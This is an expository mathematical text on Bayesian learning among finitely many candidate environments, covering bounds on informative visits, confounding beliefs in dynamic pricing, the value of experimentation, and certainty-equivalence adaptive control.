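Whatever the policy, the states that a run visits infinitely often form an end-component of the true environment, with probability one. For a policy that keeps trying every action compatible with its goal, Chatterjee and colleagues distinguish three kinds of component:

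- Under some rival, the agent would sooner or later leave the component. Each further step inside is then evidence against that rival.
- The component exists under every candidate and contains a distinguishing pair, which the agent can sample.
- The component exists under every candidate, and all of them agree everywhere in it. The posterior then stays where it is for as long as the agent remains inside.

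### A bound that holds for every policy

The main result of Bordais and Raskin about learning, their Theorem 5, doesn't require the agent to sample in any organized way. Take a process with $k$ candidates, any prior and any $\varepsilon > 0$. There is a number $m$ such that for every policy $\pi$, every starting state and every choice of the true environment $\mu$,

$$P_\mu^\pi\big(\text{at least } m \text{ informative visits, and no posterior ever at or below } \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

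The number $m$ depends on the transition probabilities and on $\varepsilon$, but not on the policy or the prior. It grows polynomially in $k$, in $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ and in $2^l$, where $l$ is the number of bits needed to write down any transition probability.

This bounds the probability that two things happen together, and it would be false if restricted to the runs in which the agent makes $m$ visits. Suppose a player stops drawing as soon as either deck's posterior falls to $\varepsilon$. The player makes many draws only in the rare runs where the evidence stays balanced, so in every run that reaches draw $m$, both posteriors were still above $\varepsilon$ before that draw.

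#### The proof

The log of a rival environment's odds relative to the true one is a sum with one term for each move. The proof shows that this sum almost always becomes very negative after enough visits that distinguish the two environments.

The average term at such a visit is minus the KL divergence $D$. It is negative, but the proof needs a single $\eta < 0$ that is an upper bound on this average at every distinguishing pair. Bordais and Raskin get this from a sharpened form of the inequality between the geometric and arithmetic means, in which the geometric mean of a set of non-negative numbers is at most their arithmetic mean minus the variance of their square roots. Here the numbers are the likelihood ratios $\nu/\mu$, weighted by the true probabilities. Their geometric mean is $e^{-D}$ and their arithmetic mean is at most 1. The inequality gives $e^{-D} \le \rho^2$, which is the relation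 $D \ge -2\ln\rho$ between divergence and affinity. The paper then keeps only one term of the variance, from a next state to which the rival assigns more than its true probability. This makes $\eta$ easy to compute but much weaker.

The next step is to show that the sum stays close to its downward trend. Hoeffding's inequality in its usual form requires independent terms, and these aren't independent, because the agent chooses where to go next after seeing what has happened so far. But the lemma behind the inequality concerns one term at a time. If a random quantity $X$ lies between $a$ and $b$, then for every $\lambda > 0$

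$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(X-\mathbb{E}X)}\big] \le e^{\lambda^2(b-a)^2/8}.$$

This holds for each visit given everything before it, whichever pair the agent has chosen. The factors can therefore be multiplied together visit by visit. If $S_n$ is the sum over the first $n$ visits, the result is

$$P\big(n \text{ visits happen and } S_n \ge n\eta + t\big) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2t^2}{n(b-a)^2}\right).$$

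Bordais and Raskin set $t$ to half of $n|\eta|$, so in all but a few runs the fall is at least half its expected size.

Revealing observations take the log odds to minus infinity, so no lower limit $a$ exists. Where a rival rules out a move that is possible in the true environment, each visit eliminates the rival with probability at least $p$, the smallest positive transition probability. The proof therefore gives these visits a score of zero in $S_n$ and counts them separately. The chance that the rival survives $n_1$ of them is at most $(1-p)^{n_1}$. The other outcomes of these visits may have raised a surviving rival's odds, so the proof requires a larger fall in $S_n$ to compensate.

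Finally, different visits may distinguish the truth from different rivals. If two candidates disagree at a state-action pair, at least one of them disagrees with the truth there, so every informative visit distinguishes the truth from some rival. Among any $m$ informative visits, at least $m/k$ distinguish the truth from the same rival.

#### The parts of the formula

Let $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ be the largest and smallest ratios between two candidates' probabilities for the same move, and let $r_{+}$ be the smallest ratio above 1. The paper's drift bound is

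$$\eta = \ln(1 - p\,\iota), \qquad \iota = \min\big((\sqrt{r_{+}}-1)^2,\,1\big),$$

and the number of visits comes from four further definitions:

$$n_1 = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(2k/\varepsilon)}{-\ln(1-p)} \right\rceil, \qquad n_2 = \big\lceil 2\ln(1/\varepsilon) + n_1 \ln r_{\max} \big\rceil,$$

$$n_3 = \left\lceil \frac{2\ln(2k/\varepsilon)\,\big(\ln(r_{\max}/r_{\min})\big)^2}{\eta^2} + \frac{2n_2}{|\eta|} \right\rceil, \qquad m = k\,(n_1+n_3).$$

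(The ratios in $r_{\min}$ have to be positive ones. The paper's definition also admits zero, which would make $m$ infinite whenever a revealing observation is possible, but the proof never uses those ratios.)

$n_1$ is the number of visits after which a rival that could have been ruled out has at most an $\varepsilon/2k$ chance of remaining.

$n_2$ is a distance in nats rather than a number of visits. If no posterior has yet fallen to $\varepsilon$, a rival's odds are at most $1/\varepsilon$, so their logarithm has to fall by at most $2\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ for the odds to reach $\varepsilon$. The other term covers any increase in the rival's log-odds over up to $n_1$ visits that could have eliminated it but didn't.

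The number of remaining visits is $n_3$. Its first term makes the Hoeffding bound at most $\varepsilon/2k$, and its second makes half of the expected fall at least $n_2$. The factor $k$ in $m$ is included because the visits may be spread over different rivals.

### What the visits don't settle

The theorem is stated in terms of the number of visits and does not determine when or whether they occur. It holds trivially for a player who never draws a card. A policy may also make some informative visits and then stop for good because its preferred action no longer distinguishes the candidates.

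Nor does the theorem remove all the rivals. It only says that some candidate's posterior falls to $\varepsilon$. Suppose there are two piles of cards on a table, and each pile is either deck 1 or deck 2. The candidates are:

- both piles are deck 2, which is the truth;
- the left pile is deck 2 and the right pile is deck 1;
- both piles are deck 1.

A player who draws only from the left pile makes an informative visit every time, since one candidate disagrees with the other two about that pile. The probability of the candidate with deck 1 on both sides soon becomes negligible. The odds between the other two stay at their prior value, even after a million draws. To tell those two apart, the player has to draw from the right pile.

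The candidate whose posterior falls can be the true one. In the three-card game with even prior odds and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the wrong deck is the first to lead by seven with probability 1/129, and such a run still counts as a success under the theorem. Ville's inequality keeps this probability small, as in the earlier bound on how far the true candidate's posterior can fall.

### Dropping a candidate

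These gaps don't matter for the purpose Bordais and Raskin had in mind, which was to compute how well the best policy can do. Their *value* is the highest probability of reaching a goal that any policy can achieve, averaged over the prior. (The goals they allow are more general, and can also depend on which states recur forever.)

A candidate with a small posterior has little effect on the highest average probability of success that any policy can achieve. A policy's average probability of success is the sum of each candidate's posterior times the policy's probability of success under that candidate. Moving the least probable candidate's posterior, $b$, to another candidate changes this sum by at most $b$, because success probabilities lie between 0 and 1. This holds for every policy, so the highest average also changes by at most $b$. If the posteriors are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the agent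 can plan as though they were 0.91, 0.09 and 0 and misjudge the highest average by at most 0.01.

Bordais and Raskin call dropping an improbable candidate *truncation*. It is an approximation, unlike removing a candidate that a revealing observation has ruled out. If the dropped candidate is the true one, the resulting plan may do very badly. The error is small only on average, because the agent thinks that case is improbable.

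Their algorithm works out the value recursively. It starts with a belief and a budget of $m$ informative visits.

1. If one candidate is left, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard methods solve.
2. If the smallest posterior is below a set threshold, or the budget has run out, the algorithm truncates the belief and starts again with fewer candidates and a full budget.
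3. Otherwise, it considers each distinguishing pair and each next state that could follow. It updates the belief, takes one visit off the budget and calls itself to find the value from there. (If the move rules out a candidate, the budget goes back to full.)
4. It replaces each distinguishing pair by a lottery that wins with the average of the values found in step 3. Everywhere else the candidates agree, so what remains is an ordinary Markov decision process.

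Step 4 shows why the theorem doesn't need to guarantee any visits. If the agent stops making them, it stays where all the remaining candidates behave identically, so it can plan there without knowing which one is true.

To keep the total error to at most $\gamma$, Bordais and Raskin allow an error of $\gamma/k$ for each candidate removed and divide it equally among three sources. These are truncating a posterior of at most $\gamma/3k$, rounding, and runs that use up the budget while every posterior is still above $\gamma/3k$. The algorithm may be badly wrong about those runs, but by Theorem 5 their probability is at most $\gamma/3k$.

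The depth of the recursion is at most $k \cdot m$, so the memory needed depends on $m$. Since $m$ is polynomial in $2^l$, the memory is at most exponential in the size of the input. It is polynomial if the input gives probabilities in unary, where 1/1000 takes about a thousand symbols. The same bounds apply to the worst-case value, because the algorithm can run on a fine grid of priors and take the lowest answer. The earlier method of Chatterjee and colleagues needed doubly exponential memory for that problem.

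### A simpler bound from the affinity

An elementary argument, different from the paper's, gives a much smaller number of visits and needs no separate case for revealing observations. It uses the affinity $\rho(\mu,\nu)$, the average factor by which one observation multiplies the square root of the rival's odds.

Let $\rho_j$ be the affinity of the truth and the rival at the $j$-th state-action pair the agent visits. It equals 1 if the two agree there. Divide the square root of the odds by all the affinities so far:

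$$M_t = \frac{\sqrt{R_t(\nu)}}{\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_t}.$$

At the next step, the numerator is multiplied by a factor that averages $\rho_{t+1}$ and the denominator by exactly $\rho_{t+1}$, so the expected value of $M_{t+1}$ is $M_t$. This holds whichever action the agent chooses, because the action determines $\rho_{t+1}$ before the next state appears. The exception is an affinity of zero, which means that the next state is certain to rule out the rival. In that case, setting $M$ to zero from then on lowers its expected value. So $M_t$ is a non-negative supermartingale under every policy, and Ville's inequality applies to it.

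Suppose the agent has made $n$ visits with affinity at most $\rho < 1$. The other affinities are at most 1, so the denominator is at most $\rho^n$. If the rival's odds are at least $c$ at that point or at any later time, then $M$ is at least $\sqrt{c}/\rho^n$ at that time. It started at $\sqrt{R_0}$, so by Ville's inequality

$$P_\mu^\pi\big(n \text{ such visits happen, and } R_t(\nu) \ge c \text{ at some time after them}\big) \;\le\; \rho^n\sqrt{R_0/c}.$$

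Like Theorem 5, this bounds a joint event and doesn't promise any visits. But it concerns a particular rival, and it covers the whole future after the $n$-th visit. To push the odds below $c$ for good, with a chance of failure of at most $\delta$, it is enough to make

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(1/\delta) + \frac12\ln(R_0/c)}{-\ln\rho}$$

visits. The agent doesn't know which candidate is true, but it can use the largest affinity below 1 that any two candidates have at any pair. For several rivals, the chances of failure add up.

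In these processes, the posterior concentrates on the truth if and only if each rival is either ruled out by a revealing observation or distinguished from the truth on infinitely many visits. If the agent makes infinitely many such visits, $\rho^n$ goes to zero, so by the bound the rival's odds go to zero with probability one. If it makes only finitely many and no revealing observation occurs, the odds change only finitely often, each time by a positive factor, so they settle at a positive value.

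The same argument gives a version of Theorem 5. While no posterior has fallen to $\varepsilon$, a rival's odds stay between $\varepsilon$ and $1/\varepsilon$, so the square root in the bound is at most $1/\varepsilon$. With $k-1$ rivals to allow for, it is enough to have

$$(k-1)\left\lceil \frac{2\ln(1/\varepsilon) + \ln(k-1)}{-\ln\rho} \right\rceil$$

informative visits, where $\rho$ is again the largest affinity below 1.

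### The bounds on the three-card decks

These numbers can be far apart, as the two decks show. We count only the draws, since a guess ends the game. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and even prior odds, the true deck again needs a lead of seven, which takes 21 draws on average.

For the affinity bound, $\rho = 2\sqrt2/3$ and $-\ln\rho$ is 0.0589. The starting odds are 1 and the target is $c = 1/99$, so the required number of draws is

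$$\frac{\ln 100 + \frac12 \ln 99}{0.0589} = \frac{4.605+2.298}{0.0589} \approx 117.2,$$

which rounds up to 118.

For the paper's formula, $k = 2$ and $p = 1/3$. The ratios are 2 and 1/2, and $r_{+} = 2$. This gives $\eta = \ln\big(1-\frac13(\sqrt2-1)^2\big) = -0.0589$. (It happens to equal $\ln\rho$ here, because the two decks mirror each other.) Then $n_1 = 15$, $n_2 = 20$ and $n_3 = 7{,}320$, and

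$$m = 2\,(15 + 7{,}320) = 14{,}670.$$

These figures use natural logarithms. Parts of the paper's proof use base 2, which raises $m$ to about 20,600.

| Requirement for the three-card decks | Draws |
| --- | --- |
| Average wait until the true deck leads by seven | 21 |
| The true deck has led by seven at some point, with probability 99% (exact) | 67 |
| The wrong deck is below 1% from then on, with probability 99% (exact) | 87 |
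| The same guarantee from the affinity bound | 118 |
| The guarantee of Theorem 5, for any prior, from the affinity bound | 157 |
| The guarantee of Theorem 5, for any prior, from the paper's $m$ | 14,670 |

The exact figure of 87 is higher than 21 because an average is a poor guide to the slowest runs, and because a lead of seven can shrink after the player first reaches it. The affinity bound is about a third higher than 87.

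The value of $m$ is as high as 14,670 mainly because the drift bound is weak. The log odds fall by 0.231 nats per draw, almost four times $|\eta|$, and the main term of $n_3$ contains the square of $\eta$. Using the true drift in the formula reduces $m$ to 1,240. The rest of the excess comes from allowances that this example doesn't need: for revealing observations, for visits spread over several rivals, for a very unfavourable prior, and for losing half of the expected fall to chance. Hoeffding's inequality itself isn't the cause, because applying it directly to the draws, with the true drift and even prior odds, shows that 120 draws are enough to bring the wrong deck's posterior probability below 1 per cent with probability 99 per cent.

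The gap can widen when the candidates are more alike. If the smallest difference between them halves while some other pair keeps $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ unchanged, $|\eta|$ falls to about a quarter and the main term of $n_3$ grows about sixteenfold. The affinity bound grows about fourfold, as does the number of draws needed in practice. This doesn't affect Bordais and Raskin's result about memory, which only needs some polynomial bound on the number of visits, but the affinity bound is more useful for an agent that wants to know when it has seen enough.

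## A seller unsure between two demand curves

The bounds for decision processes rely on every informative visit providing at least a fixed amount of evidence. A seller who can charge any price in a range has no such minimum. The seller may learn something from every customer and still never find out which demand curve is true, because each response provides less information than the last.

Harrison and colleagues analyse this case in detail. They became interested in it through consumer lending, where a bank can quote each applicant a different interest rate and sees only whether the applicant accepts.

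### Two lines that cross

Customers arrive one at a time. The seller quotes each of them a price $p$ between 0.5 and 1.5, and the customer buys or refuses. The probability of a sale follows one of two lines:

$$\text{curve 0: } 1.4 - 0.9p, \qquad \text{curve 1: } 0.8 - 0.3p.$$

The product costs nothing to make, so the expected profit is the price times the probability of a sale. Under curve 0 the best price is 0.78, which earns 0.544 per customer. Under curve 1 it is 1.33, which earns 0.533. The curves cross at $p = 1$, where a customer buys with probability 1/2 under either curve. This is an *uninformative price*, meaning that the seller's belief stays the same whatever the customer does.

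Let $q$ be the seller's posterior probability for curve 1. The seller follows the *myopic Bayesian policy*, which means charging the price with the highest expected profit from the next customer and ignoring what the response might teach. Averaging the two lines with weights $1-q$ and $q$ gives another line, whose best price is

$$\varphi(q) = \frac{1.4 - 0.6q}{1.8 - 1.2q} = \frac{7-3q}{9-6q}.$$

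This price rises steadily from 0.78 at $q=0$ to 1.33 at $q=1$ and equals 1 when $q = 2/3$. So 2/3 is a *confounding belief*. A seller who holds it charges 1, learns nothing, and so keeps charging 1.

Starting with a prior of exactly 2/3 would be a coincidence, but the seller's belief can also converge to 2/3 from other priors.

### Why the belief can't cross 2/3

Suppose $q$ is below 2/3, so that the price is below 1. Customers at such a price are more likely to buy under curve 0, so a sale lowers $q$ and only a refusal can raise it. At the price $\varphi(q)$, a refusal multiplies the odds of curve 1 by $(13-7q)/(9-q)$. A belief of 2/3 corresponds to odds of 2, and the distance left after the refusal is

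$$2 - \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{13-7q}{9-q} = \frac{3\,(2-3q)(3-q)}{(1-q)(9-q)}.$$

This is positive whenever $q < 2/3$, so the odds stay below 2. If $q$ is above 2/3, the price is above 1 and a refusal lowers $q$ instead. The expression is then negative, so the odds stay above 2. A seller who starts on one side of the confounding belief stays on that side forever. For example, at $q = 1/2$ the price is 0.917, and a refusal raises $q$ to 0.528 while a sale lowers it to 0.477.

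Harrison and colleagues prove that the seller's belief cannot jump across the confounding belief for any pair of linear demand curves that has one. In their numerical experiments with other families of curves, the seller's belief usually could not jump across it either.

When the belief is close to 2/3, a refusal reduces its distance from 2/3 by about 16 per cent and a sale increases it by about 16 per cent, with nearly equal probability. One of each multiplies the distance by $0.84 \times 1.16 = 0.974$, so equal numbers of sales and refusals bring the belief closer to 2/3. If $g$ is the distance, the KL divergence from one response is about $0.26g^2$ nats. In runs that converge to 2/3, $g$ shrinks exponentially, so the total information the seller gets is finite even with infinitely many customers.

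### The chance of getting stuck

If a seller starts with an even prior, the belief converges under any policy. The limit can't lie strictly between 0 and 2/3, because the price at such a belief is informative and the belief would keep moving. The limit is therefore either 0, which is certainty that curve 0 is true, or 2/3.

If curve 1 is true, the seller's belief cannot converge to 0, because the seller never becomes certain of a falsehood. The belief therefore converges to 2/3 with probability one, and the seller never learns which curve is true.

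If curve 0 is true, the odds of curve 1 are a martingale. They start at 1, stay below 2, and converge to either 0, where the seller learns the truth, or 2, where the seller gets stuck. By Doob's optional stopping theorem, the average limit of a bounded martingale equals its starting value. If $x$ is the probability of getting stuck, then $2x = 1$, so the seller fails to learn the truth half the time.

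For any prior $q_0$ below the confounding belief $\hat q$, the same calculation gives

$$P_0(\text{stuck}) = \frac{q_0/(1-q_0)}{\hat q/(1-\hat q)},$$

which Harrison and colleagues obtain by applying the theorem to $q$ instead of the odds. With a prior of 0.1 on curve 1, the seller gets stuck in one case out of 18 if curve 0 is true, but still always gets stuck if curve 1 is true. Above 2/3 the curves change places. A seller who starts at 0.8 always gets stuck if curve 0 is true, and half the time if curve 1 is. The seller can learn the truth only by starting on the right side of 2/3, and even then may not.

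A stuck seller earns 0.5 per customer. That is 6.25 per cent less than the best possible profit under curve 1 and 8.2 per cent less under curve 0.

### A pair of curves that the seller always tells apart

In a second example, the same policy works well. The seller can charge anything from 0 to 4, and the two demand curves have the S-shaped *logit* form:

$$\text{curve 0: } \frac{1}{1+e^{10p-10}}, \qquad \text{curve 1: } \frac{1}{1+e^{0.5p-1}}.$$

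Under curve 0, sales collapse once the price goes much above 1, while under curve 1 they decline slowly. The best price is 0.80 under curve 0 and 3.13 under curve 1. A compromise such as 2 would sell to almost nobody under curve 0 and earn less than 3.13 would under curve 1, so expected profit has two peaks when the seller is unsure. As $q$ passes 0.54, the peak at the higher price becomes the taller one, and the seller's price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12.

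These curves also have an uninformative price, 0.95, but it lies inside the gap, so no belief leads the seller to charge it and there is no confounding belief. At a price of 3.12, a customer buys with probability 0.36 under curve 1 and less than one in a billion under curve 0, so a single sale is almost conclusive evidence for curve 1.

Harrison and colleagues call a policy *discriminative* if, for some $\varepsilon > 0$, the two sale probabilities differ by more than $\varepsilon$ at every price the seller might charge. In the logit example, the difference is always at least about 0.15. They prove that under such a policy, the average posterior probability of the wrong curve falls exponentially with the number of customers. Their proof uses a lower bound of $2\varepsilon^2$ on the KL divergence per customer and an inequality for martingales with bounded steps.

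The affinity gives the result more directly. When two sale probabilities differ by at least $\varepsilon$, the affinity is at most $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$. A rival's posterior is never more than the square root of its odds, so after $t$ customers it averages at most

$$\sqrt{R_0}\,(1-\varepsilon^2)^{t/2}.$$

Harrison and colleagues simulated 10,000 sequences of customers for each example, with an even prior and each curve true half the time. They measured the loss relative to a seller who knows the true curve, in units of that seller's average profit per customer. In the logit example, the loss levelled off at about 3.8. With the linear curves it was 14.5 after 250 customers and 27.4 after 500, and it kept growing.

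The stuck probabilities account for this growth. If curve 1 is true, the seller always ends up losing 6.25 per cent of the profit from each customer; if curve 0 is true, the seller loses 8.2 per cent half the time. Averaged across the two curves, the loss is 5.2 per cent, or 12.9 customers' worth of profit over 250 customers, which matches the simulated increase.

### Two repairs

The first fix is to forbid prices less than $\delta$ away from the uninformative price, 1. The seller still chooses the price with the highest expected profit among those allowed. This policy is discriminative, so the seller learns exponentially fast and the total loss stays below a constant no matter how many customers arrive. The table gives the average losses for the linear curves over 100,000 simulated sequences.

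| Minimum distance from a price of 1 | Loss after 100 customers | After 1,000 | After 2,000 | After 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 6.0 | 32.3 | 37.9 | 39.6 |
| 0.10 | 5.7 | 17.3 | 17.8 | 18.3 |
| 0.15 | 5.2 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.20 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 6.9 |

(The small decreases along the last row are simulation noise.) The widest band does best because the seller gets more evidence from each customer near the confounding belief. But the band has to leave both best prices available, and curve 0's best price is only 0.22 below 1. If curve 0 were true, a band wide enough to exclude that price would make the seller lose a little on every customer forever. The 2010 preprint states the theorem for any band that leaves some price available, but its proof relies on the best prices being allowed.

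The second repair depends on the belief instead of the price. The seller charges a fixed experimental price while $q$ is within some distance of 2/3 and follows the myopic policy otherwise. The best setting Harrison and colleagues tried was a price of 0.5 whenever $q$ is within 0.3 of 2/3. The loss after 2,000 customers was 4.1. The unmodified policy, at the rate it loses money, would have lost about 105.

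A seller with an even prior therefore starts out experimenting. Charging 0.5 costs the seller 13 per cent of the possible profit under curve 0 and 39 per cent under curve 1. It is still better than experimenting at 0.83 over the same range of beliefs, which leads to a loss of 14.6. The sale probabilities differ by 0.3 at a price of 0.5 and by only 0.1 at 0.83, so the seller gets more than ten times as much evidence per customer at the lower price. If the experimental price is 1, the seller never stops charging it and loses 144.

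The preprint proves that the loss stays bounded under both repairs. In the abstract of the 2012 journal version, Harrison and colleagues claim this only for the first repair, under one additional assumption.

A bounded loss is possible because there are only two candidates. In *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, Keskin and Zeevi (2014) study a seller who knows that demand is linear but doesn't know its slope or intercept, each of which can take any value in a range. Some wrong line is always very close to the true one, so the smallest achievable loss over $T$ periods grows like $\sqrt T$, or like $\log T$ if the seller already knows the demand at one price.

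Sellers in this setting often estimate the demand line from past sales and charge the price that would be best if the estimate were exact. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed in 1982 that the estimates may never reach the truth, and the same failure occurs when a controller acts on estimated parameters in a Markov chain. Most fixes resemble the two above. Arnoud den Boer and Bert Zwart keep prices out of intervals around the uninformative ones. Josef Broder and Paat Rusmevichientong schedule experimental prices at the start of each cycle, and the cycles grow longer over time.

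### Does foresight help?

The myopic seller's failure may come from ignoring the future value of information, so the natural comparison is with a seller who plans optimally. Economists usually model such planning with a *discount factor* $\delta$ between 0 and 1, so that each period's profit counts $\delta$ times as much as the previous period's. The optimal seller maximizes the discounted total and gives up some profit now whenever the information gained is worth more than the profit lost.

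Michael Rothschild asked in 1974 whether such a seller is certain to learn the true demand curve eventually. As Harrison and colleagues recount, a seller with a finite set of prices is in general not certain to learn it.

A small example shows how this happens. At a price of 0.5 every customer buys. At a price of 1, a customer buys with probability 0.6 if demand is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. The higher price is better by 0.1 per customer if demand is strong and worse by 0.2 if it is weak. Let $q$ now be the probability of strong demand. Trying the higher price once costs $0.2 - 0.3q$ on average. Even if that one trial revealed the truth completely, the later gains would be worth at most

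$$0.1\,q\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.95$, the cost exceeds this whenever $q$ is below 1/11. An optimal seller with such a belief charges 0.5 forever and learns nothing more. Five refusals in a row lower an even prior to below 1/11. If demand is strong, this happens about 1 per cent of the time, and the seller then switches to 0.5 permanently, if not earlier. A discount factor of 0.99 lowers the threshold to 1/51, but no discount factor below 1 lowers it to zero.

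Experimenting has a minimum cost in this example because the seller has only two prices. With a continuous range of prices, the seller could try a price slightly different from 1 at almost no cost. Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that even then an optimal seller may never learn the truth. McLennan's model also has two linear demand curves, and for some choices of the lines, the optimal seller's belief converges to the confounding belief with positive probability.

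#### Why a cheap experiment may not pay

In the linear example, when the belief is 2/3, charging $1-x$ instead of 1 reduces the expected profit from the current customer by $x^2/2$. The customer's response then moves the belief up or down by about $0.27x$. Adjusting the price to the new belief raises the expected profit from each later customer by about $0.0128x^2$.

The cost of a small experiment and the value of the information it provides are both proportional to $x^2$, so making the experiment smaller shrinks both amounts without changing which is larger. Without discounting, the seller would need 39 later customers to recover the cost, and with discounting, $\delta$ would have to be above 0.975.

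This calculation counts only the first response, but a seller who plans ahead can also learn from later ones. If we account for them by replacing the value of the future with a quadratic function of the belief near 2/3, the threshold for the discount factor falls to about 0.91. Above that threshold, charging exactly 1 at a belief of 2/3 can't be optimal.

Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, prove that under certain smoothness conditions, the optimal policy is close to the myopic one when the discount factor is small enough. In that case, if the myopic agent's belief can converge to a confounding belief in the way their theorem describes, so can the optimal agent's.

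They also explain that when the agent is patient, with a discount factor close to 1, it is generally a mistake to choose an action that is nearly uninformative. As the belief changes, the optimal price therefore has to jump from one side of the uninformative price to the other, as the myopic price does in the logit example. At the belief where it jumps, two prices are equally good.

Wieland's *Learning by Doing and the Value of Optimal Experimentation* computes such a jump. An agent chooses $x$ and observes either $4-x$ or $x-1$, plus normally distributed noise. The agent wants the observation as close to zero as possible, so the best choice is $x=4$ if the first line is true and $x=1$ if the second is. The lines cross at $x=2.5$, which is also the myopic choice when the two are equally probable.

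With a discount factor of 0.75, the optimal choice jumps over 2.5 at that belief. In one of Wieland's simulated runs, the first line was true and the agent initially gave it a probability of 0.1. The myopic agent's belief converged to 1/2, while the optimal agent learned the truth from the same sequence of random shocks. In a second run, both learned the truth, but the myopic agent took longer. Wieland notes that if the discount factor is small enough, the optimal policy may differ little from the myopic one, and learning may then be slow or incomplete.

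#### When learning is complete

Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, showed that complete learning is optimal in some cases and not in others. Nicholas Kiefer and Yaw Nyarko extended the analysis to linear regressions in 1989, and Wieland uses their results to list three conditions that a limit belief and the action that goes with it must satisfy:

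- further observations leave the belief unchanged;
- the agent predicts the average result of that action correctly;
- the action maximizes the immediate expected reward, given the belief.

The third condition applies even to an agent that cares about the future, because once there is nothing more to learn from the action, the agent has no reason to give up reward for information. An optimal agent can therefore only get stuck at a belief that would also be confounding for a myopic one. If there is no such belief, the agent learns the truth. Wieland's example has no such belief whenever both lines slope in the same direction, because they then can't cross between the two best choices.

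Wieland reports that Philippe Aghion, Patrick Bolton, Christopher Harris and Bruno Jullien found in 1991 that local properties of the payoff function, such as its smoothness, are crucial to whether the agent eventually obtains the highest possible payoff. The seller's case suggests why. If expected profit had a sharp peak at a price of 1, a small experiment would cost an amount proportional to $x$. For small enough $x$, information worth only $x^2$ could not cover that cost, whatever the discount factor.

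A confounding belief doesn't always attract nearby beliefs. Loertscher and McLennan study the factor by which one observation multiplies the agent's distance from the confounding belief. If the average logarithm of this factor is negative in every direction from the confounding belief, a belief that starts close enough has a positive probability of converging to it. If the average is positive in every direction, that probability is zero. For the linear demand curves, the average is $\frac12\ln(0.84 \times 1.16)$, about $-0.013$.

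This condition doesn't require a barrier that the belief can't cross. The two authors construct examples with any finite number of candidates. With more than two, an observation can also change the odds among the candidates without bringing the belief closer to the confounding belief. If all observations do this, the agent's belief can't converge to the confounding one.

These failures depend on discounting. Harrison and colleagues prove that if the seller's belief can settle without reaching certainty, the expected loss relative to an informed seller grows in proportion to the number of customers (unless the uninformative price is the best one). A seller who counts all customers equally over a long enough horizon therefore loses more by getting stuck than by experimenting. Discounting makes the total future loss finite, so it can be smaller than the cost of experimenting.

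A price is uninformative if both demand curves give the same probability of each outcome there. When the seller observes only whether a customer buys, this requires only one equation to hold, which happens wherever the curves cross. If a customer could buy zero, one or two units, two equations would have to hold at the same price, which would usually take a coincidence. Loertscher and McLennan conclude that this kind of failure to learn is typical only when each observation has two possible outcomes.

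They describe one exception, in which the law long required a firm to charge one particular price but no longer does. The firm's ample sales data at that price have ruled out every demand curve that doesn't fit them. The remaining curves all predict the same sales at the old price, so the firm learns nothing more by continuing to charge it.

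## A controller that acts on one candidate at a time

The seller in the last section averaged the two demand curves and could charge a price that was best under neither. Many controllers instead pick one candidate $\nu$ at each step and follow a policy $\pi_\nu$ that is best if $\nu$ is the true environment. This is convenient because planning for a single known Markov decision process is a standard problem. The controller can pick the most likely candidate or draw one at random from the posterior. We consider both methods for finitely many candidate transition rules, where the goal is to maximize long-run average reward.

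### Following the most likely candidate

In engineering, a *certainty equivalence* controller estimates the environment and then acts as though the estimate were certain. A small example shows how this can fail.

A machine is either working or down. A working machine breaks down with probability 0.2 each day. Each day it is down, the operator tries one of two repair methods. Method A succeeds with probability 0.6. Method B succeeds with probability 0.8 under the candidate good-B and 0.2 under the candidate bad-B. The candidates are otherwise identical.

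If each repair attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the machine works on a share $p/(p+0.2)$ of days in the long run. This share is 75 per cent with method A, whereas with method B it is 80 per cent under good-B and 50 per cent under bad-B. So the best policy for good-B uses method B, and the best policy for bad-B uses method A.

Suppose good-B is true, and the operator starts with no evidence and breaks ties in favour of good-B. Each success with B makes good-B four times as likely relative to bad-B, and each failure makes it a quarter as likely. Once failures outnumber successes by one, bad-B is more likely and the operator switches to A. Both candidates give A the same chance of success, so results from A don't change their relative likelihood, and the operator never goes back to B.

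The probability $x$ that failures ever outnumber successes satisfies $x = 0.2 + 0.8x^2$, which gives $x = 1/4$. Most of this probability comes from the first attempt, which fails one time in five. The operator therefore settles on the wrong candidate in a quarter of all runs, and in those runs it permanently loses five percentage points of working time. If ties went to bad-B instead, the operator would settle on the wrong candidate in every run.

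A prior can help much more here than when an agent only watches. If the operator follows the candidate with the highest posterior and starts at 16 to 1 for good-B, it drops good-B only if failures get three ahead of successes, which has probability 1/64.

#### The theorem of Borkar and Varaiya

Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set*, described exactly what such a controller learns. Their controller has a finite set of candidates, each with a fixed policy, and always follows the policy of the candidate with the highest likelihood. They proved that its estimate converges to some candidate $\hat\nu$ with

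$$\hat\nu(s' \mid s, \pi_{\hat\nu}(s)) = \mu(s' \mid s, \pi_{\hat\nu}(s)) \quad\text{for all states } s, s'.$$

The candidate $\hat\nu$ predicts the right transitions for the actions that its own policy takes, but it may be wrong about all the others. This is called *closed-loop equivalence*, which means that observations can't distinguish the candidate from the true environment while the controller follows that policy. *Value-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Model-based Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs* (2023) points out that the limit is random. In the repair example, the limit is good-B with probability 3/4 and bad-B with probability 1/4.

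With finitely many candidates, states and actions, the theorem holds because posterior odds always converge. The ratio of a rival's likelihood to the truth's equals the rival's posterior odds under an even prior, so this ratio converges too. Each transition multiplies the ratio by one of finitely many factors. If the limit is positive, the factor must therefore be 1 from some time on. If the limit is zero, the rival's likelihood eventually stays below the truth's, so the rival can't be the most likely candidate.

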